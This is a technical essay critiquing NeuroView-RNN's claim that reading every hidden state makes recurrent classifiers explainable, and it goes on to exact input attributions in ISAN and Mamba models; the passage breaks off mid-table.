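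On UCF11, a set of videos of human actions, the NeuroView LSTM scored 78.3% and the ordinary LSTM 72.4%. Both models first pass 50 frames through a small convolutional network. But the NeuroView classifier also received the units of that convolutional network, and it trained with a learning rate ten times the ordinary model's. Either difference could have caused the improvement, so this result is weak evidence that reading every hidden state helps.

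### The missing linear baseline

If the benefit comes from having separate weights for each time step, a linear classifier applied directly to the raw series might do just as well. It also has a weight for every step, and its contributions can be attributed directly to the inputs. Barberan and colleagues did not include one. In *Back to Basics*, Dhariyal, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023) ran several on 109 UCR datasets, including many that Barberan and colleagues used. The table shows five of these, with logistic regression as the linear classifier.

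| Dataset | Best ordinary recurrent network | Best NeuroView model | Logistic regression on the raw series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adiac | 49.6% | 74.7% | 73% |
| BME | 94.7% | 99.3% | 91% |
| CBF | 99.8% | 98.6% | 85% |
| Chinatown | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98% |
| ChlorineConcentration | 60.1% | 84.0% | 78% |

On Adiac, logistic regression recovers nearly all of NeuroView-RNN's advantage. On ChlorineConcentration it recovers most of it, and another linear method, linear discriminant analysis, reaches 88% and beats every NeuroView model. The recurrent network seems to help on BME and CBF, although average pooling was already enough on CBF.

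Four more of the 20 datasets (Ham, Meat, OliveOil and Wine) come from spectroscopy, where the "time steps" are positions along a spectrum. Dhariyal and colleagues question whether such data belong in a time-series archive. Linear discriminant analysis averaged 90% accuracy across the archive's eight spectroscopy datasets, compared with 86% for the best of three leading time-series methods.

Linear classifiers on raw series are not always a good choice. Over all 109 datasets, logistic regression averaged 69%, while the three leading methods averaged 85% or 86%. These comparisons also come from separate papers with different training procedures. Still, they suggest that on some datasets the gain came from having a weight for every step, and that the recurrent network added little. In those cases, a user who wants an explanation would do better with the raw linear classifier, because its weights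 apply directly to the original inputs.

In the conference version of their paper, Barberan and colleagues consider training only the classifier, using hidden states from an already trained recurrent network. They set the idea aside because the result would be a linear model, and they state, without giving figures, that linear models do worse than deep networks. The leading methods in Dhariyal and colleagues' study, the ROCKET family, are a counterexample. They transform each series into a large number of features and then fit only a linear classifier to them. So a linear classifier can do very well on fixed features, although nobody in these papers tried one on the hidden states of a trained network.

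### The cost of a weight for every step

Each time step has its own block of weights, so all sequences must have the same length. Barberan and colleagues cut movie reviews off after 1,000 words and padded shorter ones with zeros. A recurrent network still computes a new hidden state from the previous one when its input is zero. Unless the model masks the padding, a 200-word review has 800 extra steps that contain no words but can contribute to the score.

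UCR series are a much better fit. Dau and colleagues report a criticism that the archive assumes plenty of perfectly aligned examples of equal length, while real patterns vary. The length of a person's walking cycle, for instance, varies by at least 10% in either direction. A shift of a few time steps would pair each part of the pattern with weights meant for another part. Average pooling should be less sensitive to this, since it uses the same weights at every time step.

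The number of classifier weights also grows with the length of the sequence. With n hidden units, T steps and C classes, the classifier has n·T·C weights, compared with n·C for either of the other read-outs. Series in the Rock dataset have 2,844 steps and four classes, so a model with 128 hidden units needs 2,844 × 128 × 4 = 1,456,128 weights in the classifier alone. Barberan and colleagues acknowledge the overhead but note that all their models ran on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

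The number of training examples is a more serious limit than memory. Dhariyal and colleagues list between 16 and 8,926 training series per dataset, and the Rock dataset has 20.

| Dataset | Training series | Weights, last state only | Weights, raw series | Weights, NeuroView-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20 | 512 | 11,376 | 1,456,128 |
| Wine | 57 | 256 | 468 | 59,904 |
| Adiac | 390 | 4,736 | 6,512 | 833,536 |
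| ChlorineConcentration | 467 | 384 | 498 | 63,744 |

These counts assume 128 hidden units and one value per time step, and they leave out the recurrent network's own parameters. Smaller models still have many classifier weights for each training series. The best result on Rock came from an LSTM with 32 units, whose classifier has 364,032 weights, or about 18,000 per training series. Stacking recurrent layers adds more weights, because the classifier then takes the hidden states of every layer as input. On Rock, NeuroView GRUs with one to four layers all scored 76%.

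NeuroView-RNN classified new series well despite having far more weights than training examples, but the excess affects what the weights can mean. ChlorineConcentration has 467 training series. The last-state read-out has 128 weights per class and the raw linear classifier has 166, so the training series could in principle determine the weights of either model. NeuroView-RNN has 21,248 weights per class. Even if the hidden states stayed fixed, infinitely many sets of weights would give exactly the same scores on all 467 series, much as (2, 0) and (1, 1) did for two identical inputs.

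## What NeuroView-RNN's weights do and do not show

Barberan and colleagues interpret their trained models by plotting the classifier weights against time. For each class, they average the weights of all hidden units at each time step. The resulting curve is the class's weight profile, and they treat the steps with the highest average weights as the most important for that class. The weights multiply hidden states, but a user who reads the plots this way will usually take them to be about the inputs, such as the hours of a day or the words of a review.

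### The Chinatown weights

The simplest example in the NeuroView-RNN paper is the Chinatown dataset, which has 24 time steps and two classes. The paper reports that steps 4 to 7 matter most for class 0 and steps 0 to 3 for class 1. It refers to the steps and classes only by number, so readers need another description of the dataset to judge whether this result makes sense.

The data are counts of pedestrians at a junction in Melbourne in 2017 (*Bayesian Nonparametric Detection of Anomalies in Multivariate Functional Data*, 2026). Each series covers one day, so each of its 24 steps is an hour, and step 0 is the hour after midnight. The task is to tell weekdays from weekends.

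The hours after midnight are a sensible place to look. Tang, Liu and Long (2020), in *Interpretable Time-series Classification on Few-shot Samples*, found that the counts around midnight separate the two classes best, because the street is busy at that time on weekends and nearly empty on weekdays. One day shown in aeon's *load data from web*, a documentation page for a time-series software library, has counts of 573, 375, 301 and 212 in the first four hours and 55, 34, 25 and 33 in the next four.

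Steps 4 to 7 are harder to explain, because the crowd had gone by four in the morning that day. Weekdays and weekends may still differ at that time, for instance because of early commuters. But the network's hidden state at step 4 can also still contain the count from midnight, so the weights on steps 4 to 7 could reflect the same late-night crowd. We can't tell from the plot which explanation is right.

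The signs of the weights are also hard to interpret. The example day has the label 1, and its busy night suggests a weekend. If Barberan and colleagues renumbered the labels from zero, as is common, the weekend is class 0. Its average weights are positive at steps 4 to 7 and strongly negative at steps 0 to 3, when weekend crowds are largest. A hidden unit can have a high value when few people pass, so a negative weight for the weekend can be correct. But someone who sees only the weights cannot tell whether a crowd at 1 a.m. raises or lowers the weekend score.

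### Why two classes get mirrored weights

Barberan and colleagues describe the two Chinatown profiles as "drastically different" and conclude that each class's prediction focuses on different time steps. They also observe that the positive weights for one class are negative for the other. This mirroring results from the arithmetic of training and would appear with any data.

Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss. For one series and a softmax over classes A and B, the gradients are

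gradient for A's weights = (p(A) − y(A))·Q

gradient for B's weights = (p(B) − y(B))·Q

where Q is the long vector of hidden values, p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. The two probabilities add up to 1, and so do the two values of y, so the brackets are exact opposites. If the model gives A a probability of 70% and A is correct, the brackets are −0.3 and 0.3.

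Each update therefore changes the two sets of weights by equal and opposite amounts. This is also true with Adam, the training method used here, because it rescales each gradient by the size of its recent values, and opposite gradients have the same size. The two sets are slightly imperfect mirror images only because they start from different random numbers. A model trained on random labels would also have mirrored weights.

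The Chinatown model has one profile of time-step importance for both classes, because its probabilities depend only on the difference between the two classes' weights. A step that counts for weekdays counts equally against weekends. The plots have scales of about −0.06 to 0.02 for class 0 and −0.02 to 0.06 for class 1. By the absolute size of the average weight, steps 0 to 3 matter most for both classes. Steps 4 to 7 rank first for class 0 only if one ignores negative weights.

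The gradient formula also suggests why neighbouring time steps have similar weights in Chinatown, a pattern Barberan and colleagues find interesting. Each update is a multiple of Q, and hidden states usually change gradually when the input does. Smooth hidden states therefore produce smooth weights, whether or not neighbouring hours are equally important. The weights for movie reviews are more jagged, as one would expect if consecutive words change the hidden state more abruptly.

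### Profiles for more than two classes

With more than two classes, the profiles are no longer mirror images, but still only the differences between them affect the predictions. Adding the same vector u to every class's weights changes every plotted profile, but it adds the same amount, u·Q, to every logit, so the predictions stay the same.

This affects the comparison that Barberan and colleagues make between classes on Fungi, a dataset with 18 classes and 201 time steps. They measure how alike two classes are by the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. By this measure, class 5 is similar to class 16 and dissimilar to class 9. But the similarity can change when the predictions don't. In a model with only two classes, weighted (1, 0) and (0, 1), the similarity is 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10)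 and (10, 11), which raises the similarity to 0.995 without changing the model's predictions.

Training limits the shift somewhat. Under plain gradient descent, the gradients for all classes add up to zero, so the average of the classes' weights stays at its random starting value. But Adam rescales each class's gradients separately, so with three or more classes, a component shared by all the classes' weights can build up. This may be partly why the average weights for the three Fungi classes in the plots are mostly below zero. Subtracting the average over all 18 classes before comparing their weights would remove the shared component.

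Barberan and colleagues also say the weights explain why the model misclassifies a class 5 series as class 9. But mistakes seem more likely between classes with similar weights, such as 5 and 16. Counting which classes the model confuses could test this, though their best GRU version is 98.9% accurate on Fungi, so there are few mistakes to count.

The paper's interpretation of the video model has a similar flaw. This model's classifier receives convolutional filters as well as hidden states. For one of the 11 actions, the average weights are positive for the filters in the first layer and mostly negative for the time steps. The paper suggests that the hidden states may therefore provide less useful information than the filters. But adding a large enough constant to the time-step weights of all 11 classes would make those weights positive without changing any prediction.

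A large negative weight also affects the score as much as a large positive one. In the plots, the time-step averages reach about −0.025 and the first-layer averages about 0.016, so ranking by absolute value would put the hidden states ahead. Even that ranking would be unreliable, because the filters and hidden states can have values on different scales.

### From hidden states to inputs

Even if we knew exactly how much each hidden state contributes to a class, we still wouldn't know how much each input matters, because the hidden state at step t depends on every input from step 1 to step t.

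If we change the input at step s, the earlier hidden states stay the same and all the later ones may change. The total effect on a class's logit is

change in logit = v(s)·Δq(s) + v(s+1)·Δq(s+1) + … + v(T)·Δq(T)

where v(t) holds the class's weights at step t, and Δq(t) is the change in the hidden values after the ReLU. Barberan and colleagues do not give this formula, but it follows directly from their definition of the model. The weights on step s appear only in the first term. For the first hour in Chinatown, that is one term out of 24.

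The changes Δq(t) depend on the recurrent network, which the weight profile leaves out. For a small change in the input, Δq(t) is approximately that change multiplied by one matrix of derivatives for each step from s to t. These matrices also depend on the series, so the same input can matter a lot on one day and very little on another.

A network with one hidden unit shows how far apart the two kinds of importance can be. It keeps a running total of its inputs:

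h(t) = ReLU(h(t−1) + x(t))

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 6 | 1 | 1 | |
| Hidden value | 6 | 7 | 8 | |
| Weight | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Contribution | 0 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Fall in score if the input is set to zero | 18 | 3 | 2 | 23 |

Step 3 has the largest weight and the largest contribution, and step 1 has a weight and contribution of zero. The inputs' effects rank in the opposite order. The first input accounts for 18 of the 23 points because the running total carries it into steps 2 and 3. In this network, an input's effect is its value times the sum of the weights from its step onwards, which for the first input is 6·(0 + 1 + 2) = 18.

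The size of the gap depends on how much of its old hidden state the network keeps. If a GRU's gates discard the old state at every step, h(t) depends only on x(t), and the weights on step t concern only that input. If the gates keep the old state, the classifier can put its weight on any step after the input that matters. Several hidden states may then contain nearly the same information, and training can divide the weight among them in many ways, as it can with copied inputs in a plain linear classifier.

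An LSTM can make the delay even longer by storing information in its cell state, which the classifier does not receive, and passing it to the hidden state many steps later.

### Averaging over hidden units

Averaging the weights at each step loses more information, because positive and negative weights cancel. Suppose a step has two hidden units with weights of 0.8 and −0.8. The average is zero, so the step looks irrelevant on the plot even though it can change the decision. If the hidden values are 0.9 and 0.1, the step adds 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64 to the logit, and if they are swapped, it subtracts 0.64.

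Barberan and colleagues also plot the individual weights for Chinatown on a scale of −1 to 1. The scale for the averages extends at most 0.06 in either direction, so many positive and negative weights could be canceling out. Averaging the absolute weights would avoid this but lose the sign.

The weights also don't reflect how much the hidden values vary. For example, a unit that stays near 0.5 for every series adds about 1 to a class's logit if its weight is 2, but it doesn't help distinguish one series from another. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its hidden value would give a better measure.

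This matters when Barberan and colleagues compare a simple network, a GRU and an LSTM on ChlorineConcentration. The three profiles for class 0 have a similar upward trend over the last few steps and differ in the middle. They count being able to see these different priorities as a benefit of the design. However, the hidden values in the three networks have different ranges, so the contributions may differ even where the curves are similar, and the networks may rely on the same inputs despite their different curves.

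### The deletion tests

Barberan and colleagues tested their interpretation by setting the time steps with the highest average weights to zero and remeasuring accuracy. They did this with a GRU version on Chinatown and an LSTM version on InsectWingbeat, a dataset with several classes and about 250 time steps. On InsectWingbeat, they report accuracy only for series from class 0 and also tried removing the steps with the most negative weights.

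| Steps set to zero | Chinatown, highest weights | InsectWingbeat class 0, highest weights | InsectWingbeat class 0, most negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| 1 | 72.7% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| 5 | 43.87% | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 89.5% | 70.0% | 82.2% |
| 20 | not reported | 68.3% | not reported |
| 30 | not reported | 61.1% | not reported |

Oddly, accuracy on Chinatown recovers from 43.87% to 89.5% when ten steps are removed. The NeuroView-RNN paper's explanation is that each class has only about five steps with high positive weights, so removing ten also removes steps with negative weights.

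That is possible, but in a model with two classes, the negative steps for one class are the positive steps for the other, so the result depends on which class's ranking is used to choose the steps to remove. Barberan and colleagues write that they remove the top weights for each class, which could mean that they use the ranking for each series' true class. If so, the test uses the correct answer to choose the steps and always removes the strongest evidence for that answer.

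This would explain how accuracy could fall below 50%. A model that has merely lost information should still be right about half the time, but one that has lost only the evidence for the right answer will be wrong more than half the time. Removing ten steps would then also remove some evidence for the wrong answer, so accuracy would recover. The test would confirm the signs of the weights, but not that these hours matter more than others.

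The paper also doesn't make clear what was set to zero. The main text refers to hidden-state weights and to information in the time series, while the captions for InsectWingbeat refer to the input data. There are three possibilities, and they test different things. Setting a step's term in the classifier to zero measures that step's direct effect without changing the rest of the network. Setting the hidden state to zero inside the recurrent network also erases its memory, which affects every later step. Setting the input to zero keeps the memory of earlier inputs but changes what the network adds to it.

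If they changed the inputs, zero is a poor replacement. In the city's own data, *Pedestrian Counting System (counts per hour)* (2026), a count of zero means nobody passed the sensor in that hour. An empty street after midnight is typical of a weekday, so putting zeros there replaces evidence for a weekend with evidence for a weekday. About 71% of days are weekdays, so a model that called every day a weekday would be about 71% accurate, which is suspiciously close to the 72.7% accuracy after removing one step. If they first rescaled each series to have a mean of zero, as is common with such data, a zero would stand for an average hour, which at 2 a.m. would be unusually busy for a weekday.

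That comparison assumes that the Chinatown figures are the share of all test series the model gets right, which is also uncertain. The archive has 363 Chinatown series, 20 for training and 343 for testing. Of the four reported accuracies, only 89.5% corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 343. The others may be averages of the two classes' accuracies. On that measure, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

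The paper has no random control for either dataset. Thirty steps are about 12% of an InsectWingbeat series, and it is unclear whether removing 30 random steps would lower accuracy by 20 points or by two. The negative-weight test partly makes up for this, because it removes the same number of steps and replaces them in the same way. Removing ten steps with high weights lowered accuracy by 11 points, while removing ten with negative weights did not lower it at all. This is the paper's best evidence that the profile is related to what the model depends on.

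Even so, accuracy on class 0 alone can be misleading, because a model that assigned every series to class 0 would score 100%. Removing the negative-weight steps may raise the class 0 score for series from all classes, which would improve accuracy on class 0 and reduce it on the others. The input might also have been near zero at those steps already, in which case removing it would change little. In any case, the rise to 82.2% is tiny. The percentages fit a test class of 180 series, which would mean that two more series were classified correctly.

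### Different starting weights, layers and directions

Barberan and colleagues also trained the GRU version on InsectWingbeat with three kinds of starting values for the matrix that links one hidden state to the next: orthogonal, identity and normally distributed. The orthogonal and identity values gave class 2 profiles similar to those from the default starting values. The normally distributed values gave a very different profile, with average weights between about 0 and 0.025, whereas the other profiles included negative averages.

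The caption describes the models' performance as similar, but the main text suggests that the weights can explain why performance is bad, apparently referring to the normal starting values. The text gives no accuracies for the three models. If the caption is right, two models can classify insects about equally well while their profiles highlight different time steps. Each profile may correctly describe its own classifier, but a biologist could not use either alone to decide which part of the signal identifies the insect.

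We also can't tell how much of the difference comes from the type of starting values, because the paper shows only one profile for each type. Two runs with the same type but different random numbers might differ just as much. We would expect this on Chinatown, where even a classifier with 32 hidden units has 768 weights per class and only 20 training series to determine them.

The Rock dataset provides two more case studies. The first used up to four stacked GRU layers, which had different weight profiles. In the models with two or more layers, the weights were close to zero over the early steps and varied more towards the end. This may be because the beginning of the series is unimportant, or because later hidden states have had more inputs to summarise. A model that collects information along the way could put almost no weight on its early hidden states and still depend heavily on the early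 inputs.

The second case study uses a bidirectional GRU, which runs one recurrent network forwards through the series and another backwards, and joins their hidden states at each step. Barberan and colleagues ask whether the two directions prioritise the same time steps. In the main text they conclude that the directions do not, but in the figure caption they describe the two as very similar. They give no correlation or other number that could resolve the discrepancy.

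A bidirectional model also makes it harder to link weights to inputs. At step t, the forward hidden state depends on the inputs up to t and the backward one on the inputs from t to the end, so together they cover the whole series. An input can therefore affect the classifier through forward states at all later steps and backward states at all earlier ones.

### Words in movie reviews

Movie reviews are the least suitable data for a weight profile, because the weight on position 37 is the same whether the 37th word is "terrible" or "the". Only the hidden state changes with the word, and it also depends on the 36 words before it.

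Barberan and colleagues took the five reviews with the highest logit for each class, found the ten positions with the highest weights, and listed the words there. Many were pronouns and prepositions, but the lists also included "bad", "dodgy", "unpleasant" and "pointless" for the negative class, and "mature", "happy", "perfect" and "top" for the positive class.

For each class and each way of turning words into vectors, the NeuroView-RNN paper takes the top ten positions in five reviews, which gives 50 words, and lists those that fit the class. The reviews are the ones the model scored as most clearly negative or positive, so they probably contain many sentiment words at any position. The paper also reports seeing no words like "terrible" at the top positions for the positive class, but this is unsurprising in very positive reviews. Showing that the weights find sentiment words would require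 counting such words at the top ten positions and at ten random positions in the same reviews.

The profiles looked broadly similar with Word2Vec, FastText and GloVe word vectors. Barberan and colleagues connect this to the close relationship between Word2Vec and FastText, and find it interesting that GloVe gives a similar result. A simpler reason may be that the weights belong to positions, and the reviews have the same lengths and padding with all three methods. In most positions near the 1,000th word, the classifier probably receives hidden states computed from padding.

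### What would test the remaining claims

NeuroView-RNN provides an exact account of its last layer. For any series, one can list the contribution of every hidden unit at every time step, check that the contributions (plus any constant term) add up to the logit, and calculate the effect of removing one of them from the classifier. Barberan and colleagues define explainability as the ability to be explained in a mathematical formulation, and the last layer meets that definition. An engineer could also use the contributions to decide which time steps to drop to make the classifier smaller.

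Nobody seems to have tested the design independently. A search of arXiv for the paper's title returns no later paper that uses the design, although a full citation search might find one.

Chinatown would be a good dataset to start with because it is small enough to test thoroughly. One could replace the count for a single hour with that hour's average, weighting weekdays and weekends equally, and measure how much the predictions change. Repeating this for all 24 hours and all 276 pairs of hours would take very little computing time. The results would show how well the weight profile predicts the effects of the inputs, and the same test with random hours would provide the missing control. Removing the corresponding terms from the classifier in a separate run would show how much of each effect is direct.

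Synthetic data could test whether the largest weights mark when the informative input occurs. Suppose each series has 200 steps of random noise, with a pulse at step 50 that points up for one class and down for the other. Only hidden states from step 50 onward can contain information about the class. If the largest weights are at step 50, they correctly locate the pulse, but if they are at step 120, they show only when the classifier uses information the network has stored. A network trained on the same data without the ability to carry its hidden state forward would show whether memory causes the delay.

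One could easily measure the role of chance by training each model ten times with different random seeds. After subtracting the average over classes, one could test whether the weight profiles correlate more strongly between runs with the same type of starting values than between runs with different types. It would be worth running the same test on the effects of the inputs, which might agree across runs even if the weights do not.

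## Recurrent networks without nonlinearities, whose predictions split exactly by input

NeuroView-RNN divides a class score exactly among hidden states, but it cannot divide the score among inputs, because a nonlinear activation function mixes the inputs inside each hidden state. In *Input Switched Affine Networks*, Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) removed the activation function. Their network, the ISAN, processes text one character at a time and predicts the next character. Its logits split exactly into one term per input character, plus a constant and a term for the starting state.

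### One matrix for each symbol

An ISAN has a separate matrix W and bias vector b for every symbol in its alphabet. At step t, the symbol x(t) selects which pair the network uses:

h(t) = W[x(t)]·h(t−1) + b[x(t)]

The read-out is linear, with a matrix V and a constant d:

logits(t) = V·h(t) + d

A softmax then gives the probability of each possible next character. The paper's main model has 27 symbols (the letters and the space) and 216 hidden units, so it has 27 matrices, each 216 by 216.

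Because every step only multiplies and adds, one can write the hidden state out in full. After three symbols it is

h(3) = W3·W2·W1·h(0) + W3·W2·b1 + W3·b2 + b3

where W1 and b1 are the matrix and bias of the first symbol, and so on. Each symbol's bias enters the sum once, and the matrices of the later symbols then transform it. The contribution of the symbol at step s to the logits at step t is therefore

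κ(s, t) = V·W(t)·W(t−1)·…·W(s+1)·b(s)

which is a vector with one number for each possible next character.

The product of matrices applies every later step to a character's bias, so this term is the character's share of the logits. A read-out over hidden states cannot provide that share. The term doesn't depend on anything before the character. Foerster and colleagues regard this independence as the main difference from a nonlinear network, where a string's effect depends on the hidden state at its start.

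### Why "annual" turns "reverse" into "revenue"

In the paper's main example, the network has processed " annual reve" and must predict the next letter, which could be "r" for "reverse" or "n" for "revenue". Foerster and colleagues started from a hidden state of zero and added up the contributions of " annual" and " reve" separately. With the contributions of " reve" alone, "r" is the most likely letter. The contributions of " annual" raise the logit for "n" relative to "r" enough that the network predicts "revenue".

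This explanation holds up well because " annual" is at the beginning of the text, so its contribution equals the total effect of deleting it. The contributions of " reve" don't depend on earlier characters, so leaving out the terms for " annual" gives exactly the prediction the network would make if the text started at " reve".

The same method shows how far back the network's memory goes. On average, the size of a character's contribution shrinks quickly over the ten or so characters that follow it and more slowly after that. When Foerster and colleagues kept only the most recent contributions, predictions improved rapidly as the number kept rose to about ten, then levelled off.

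They also reverse-engineered a small ISAN with 35 hidden units that had to track the nesting depth of two kinds of brackets and report each count one step late. They found a change of coordinates in which the hidden state lists the current and previous counts, and the matrix for an opening bracket increases one count by one. This explains the whole computation, which a list of contributions can't do, but the task is far simpler than predicting text.

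### What the design costs

Foerster and colleagues measured prediction quality in bits per character, the average of −log2 of the probability the model gave to the correct character. Lower is better, and giving all 27 characters equal probability would score 4.75. They used Text8, a collection of Wikipedia text, and the much larger Billion Word Benchmark.

| Task | Parameters | ISAN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
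| Text8 | 80,000 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Text8 | 320,000 | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| Text8 | 1.28 million | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Text8, bits per pair of characters | 1.3 million | 3.55 | 3.4 |
| Billion Word Benchmark | 41 million (ISAN), 44 million (LSTM) | 1.36 | 1.1 |

The ISAN matches the LSTM only on Text8, and only at the largest parameter count. On the Billion Word Benchmark, an ISAN with 18 million parameters scored 1.4 bits per character, and more than doubling its size helped little. A gap of 0.26 bits means the ISAN gives the correct character about 16% less probability, on geometric average. Foerster and colleagues tuned these models by hand because training took so long, so better settings might narrow the gap.

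Large alphabets are a problem because each symbol needs its own matrix. With pairs of characters as symbols there are 729 matrices, so each must be small if the total number of parameters is fixed. A vocabulary of 50,000 words with 216 hidden units would need about 2.3 billion parameters. The ISAN also can't take continuous inputs such as a heart trace, and the paper leaves that extension to future work.

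The separate matrices are nevertheless essential. A linear recurrent network with one matrix shared by all symbols scored 3.1 on Text8 regardless of its size. Naive Bayes, which treats the preceding characters as independent pieces of evidence, scored 3.3.

### Removing a contribution and changing the input

The contributions add up exactly, but they do not generally predict what happens if the text changes. The paper does not test this experimentally, so the argument here is reasoned from its equations. Replacing a symbol changes both its bias and its matrix, and the matrix multiplies everything that came before, so the contributions of all earlier symbols change too.

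Consider an ISAN with one hidden unit that starts at zero, a score equal to the hidden state, and the sequence A, B, C.

| | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix W | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Bias b | 4 | 0 | 1 | |
| Hidden state | 4 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| Contribution | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Change in score if the contribution is removed | +2 | 0 | −1 | |
| Change in score if the symbol is deleted | +2 | +4 | −3 | |

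B has a bias of zero, so its contribution is zero in any text. But B flips the sign of the hidden state, much as a "not" might, and deleting it changes the score more than deleting either of the others does. B's whole effect appears in the table as part of A's contribution, which is −2 with B present and 2 without it.

In general, deleting the symbol at step s changes the logits by

−κ(s, t) + V·W(t)·…·W(s+1)·(h(s−1) − W(s)·h(s−1))

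The second term is zero if the symbol's matrix leaves the previous hidden state unchanged, or if that hidden state is zero, as it is for A. This is also why the " annual" example works.

Foerster and colleagues note that a symbol's contribution includes the matrices of later symbols. However, their tests set contributions to zero without changing the text, so they don't measure the second term, which is probably large in the Text8 model. If all symbols shared one matrix, as in the network that scored 3.1 bits, replacing a symbol would change only its own contribution, and the contributions would predict the result exactly. Most of the ISAN's advantage over that network comes from giving each symbol its own matrix, but a symbol's contribution doesn't include the effect of its own matrix.

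### The choice of origin

The split also depends on where the hidden state has its zero point. This too is reasoning from the equations. Suppose we add a constant vector c to the hidden state at every step, including the start. The network makes the same predictions if we change each symbol's bias and the read-out constant to compensate:

new b = b + c − W·c

new d = d − V·c

For symbol C above, with W = 0.5 and b = 1, a shift of c = 2 changes the bias from 1 to 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. The table shows the whole split for three choices of c.

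| Shift c | Read-out constant | Starting state | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

All three networks give the same output for every text, and each row adds up exactly. But B contributes nothing in the first network, contributes positively to the class in the second, and has the largest negative contribution in the third. At about the same time, two other researchers developed a method for splitting up an LSTM's output. Foerster and colleagues call that split "exact, but not unique", which is also true of their own split.

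To analyse the bracket task, they add an extra entry to the hidden state that always equals 1, which lets them move the biases into the matrices. In this extreme case, the network has no biases, so under the original rule the symbols contribute nothing and the entire output comes from the starting state.

The origin that training finds may still be sensible. In the Text8 model, the read-out constant alone gives roughly the frequencies of the letters, as expected if a hidden state of zero meant "no information about the text". Adding the contribution of the latest letter gives roughly the frequencies of letter pairs. But this evidence comes from one trained model, and an arbitrary shift of the origin would destroy the match without making the network less accurate.

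One could also fix the origin by convention at the network's starting state. Each symbol's contribution is then the change in the logits when that symbol is added in front of the text that follows it. Under this definition, an exact split is not unique to the ISAN. One can run an LSTM on the text from step s, run it again from step s+1, and subtract, and those differences also add up exactly. The LSTM needs a separate run for every starting point, whereas the ISAN provides all the terms in one pass.

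### From the ISAN to Mamba

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) used the ISAN as a theoretical model in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They built large tables of logits from modern language models, with a row for each opening text and columns for possible continuations. The tables have approximately low rank, meaning that a small number of patterns, added together in different proportions, reproduce every row fairly well. They also proved that ISANs produce exactly the distributions for which the rank is low. An ISAN might therefore imitate a language model closely, but its contributions would explain the imitation rather than the language model itself. Their version of the ISAN also has no biases, so the original split would give its symbols no contributions.

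They prove, too, that an ISAN can express the layers of state-space models, a family of recurrent networks with a linear update. These models have become an alternative to the transformer for long sequences. A simple state-space layer computes

h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t)

y(t) = C·h(t)

with the same A, B and C at every step. In Mamba, the best-known recent version, the layer computes A, B and C afresh from the current input. This resembles the ISAN's switching, except that the input can be any vector and there is no need to store a matrix for each symbol.

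The same unrolling works here. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write the layer's output as a weighted sum of its inputs. For the third step it is

y(3) = C3·A3·A2·B1·x(1) + C3·A3·B2·x(2) + C3·B3·x(3)

A table of the coefficients, with one row per output and one column per input, looks like the weights of an attention layer, which also forms weighted sums over positions. Unlike attention weights, the coefficients can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. As in the ISAN, the first input's coefficient depends on the later inputs, here through A2, A3 and C3.

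Unrolling can be used to draw a network's decision boundaries as well as to divide up a score. In *Visualizing Linear RNNs Through Unrolling*, Casco-Rodriguez, Burley, Barberan and colleagues (2024) turned linear recurrent networks into feedforward ones for this purpose.

### What stays nonlinear

The weighted sum is exact only for the recurrence inside one Mamba layer, the scan. Before the scan, a short convolution mixes each position with its neighbours, and a nonlinear function, SiLU, acts on the result. After the scan, the layer multiplies the output by a gate computed from the input. Normalisation follows, and then the next layer. By the second layer, the "inputs" in the sum are mixtures of several words or image patches.

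To get a single map for the whole network, Ali and colleagues average the tables over all channels of a layer, add a term for the connections that skip the layer, and multiply the results across layers. Positive and negative coefficients can cancel in the average, which covers 384 channels per layer in one small vision model. Because of this averaging, and because the map leaves out the gates, it no longer splits the output exactly.

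Later methods include more of the network. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) also represents gates, activations and normalisation as matrices that depend on the input, but ignores biases. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, split Mamba's computation by pairs of tokens with a small approximation error, and describe a variant without the error. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, distribute the logit backwards, layer by layer, treating the scan's coefficients as constants. This has the same problem as the ISAN, because an input gets no credit for its effect on the coefficients.

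### Deletion tests on Mamba

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared several methods on an image model by removing patches from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measuring the area between the two logit curves. A random ranking scored about 0. The averaged and multiplied tables scored 2.43, a version that also uses gradients scored 2.68, and MambaLRP scored 4.72. When they stopped treating the scan's coefficients as constants in MambaLRP, its score fell to 0.14. So the unrolled weights contain information about what the model depends on, and holding the coefficients fixed can produce a much better ranking than following the gradient through them.

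*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) tests the links between tokens directly by cutting the connection from one token to the last token of a prompt and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. The first version of Mamba relied heavily on the final token and little on early ones, while Mamba-2 spread the influence more evenly. Cutting a connection removes a token's contribution but leaves the token in the prompt, so it can still affect the coefficients.

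Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, stay closest to the ISAN's derivation. They explain VideoMamba, a video classifier whose backward scan ends at the position the classifier uses. Within each block, they unroll the scan into exact contributions from every position. They then estimate how each contribution affects the class score, treating later blocks as if they passed the contribution on unchanged. The published map also keeps only 96 channels per block and reduces the scores of positions where channels or blocks disagree.

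Their test restores or removes the highest-ranked parts of a video and compares the areas under the two curves. These are the results for the small version of VideoMamba on three video collections.

| | Something-Something | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
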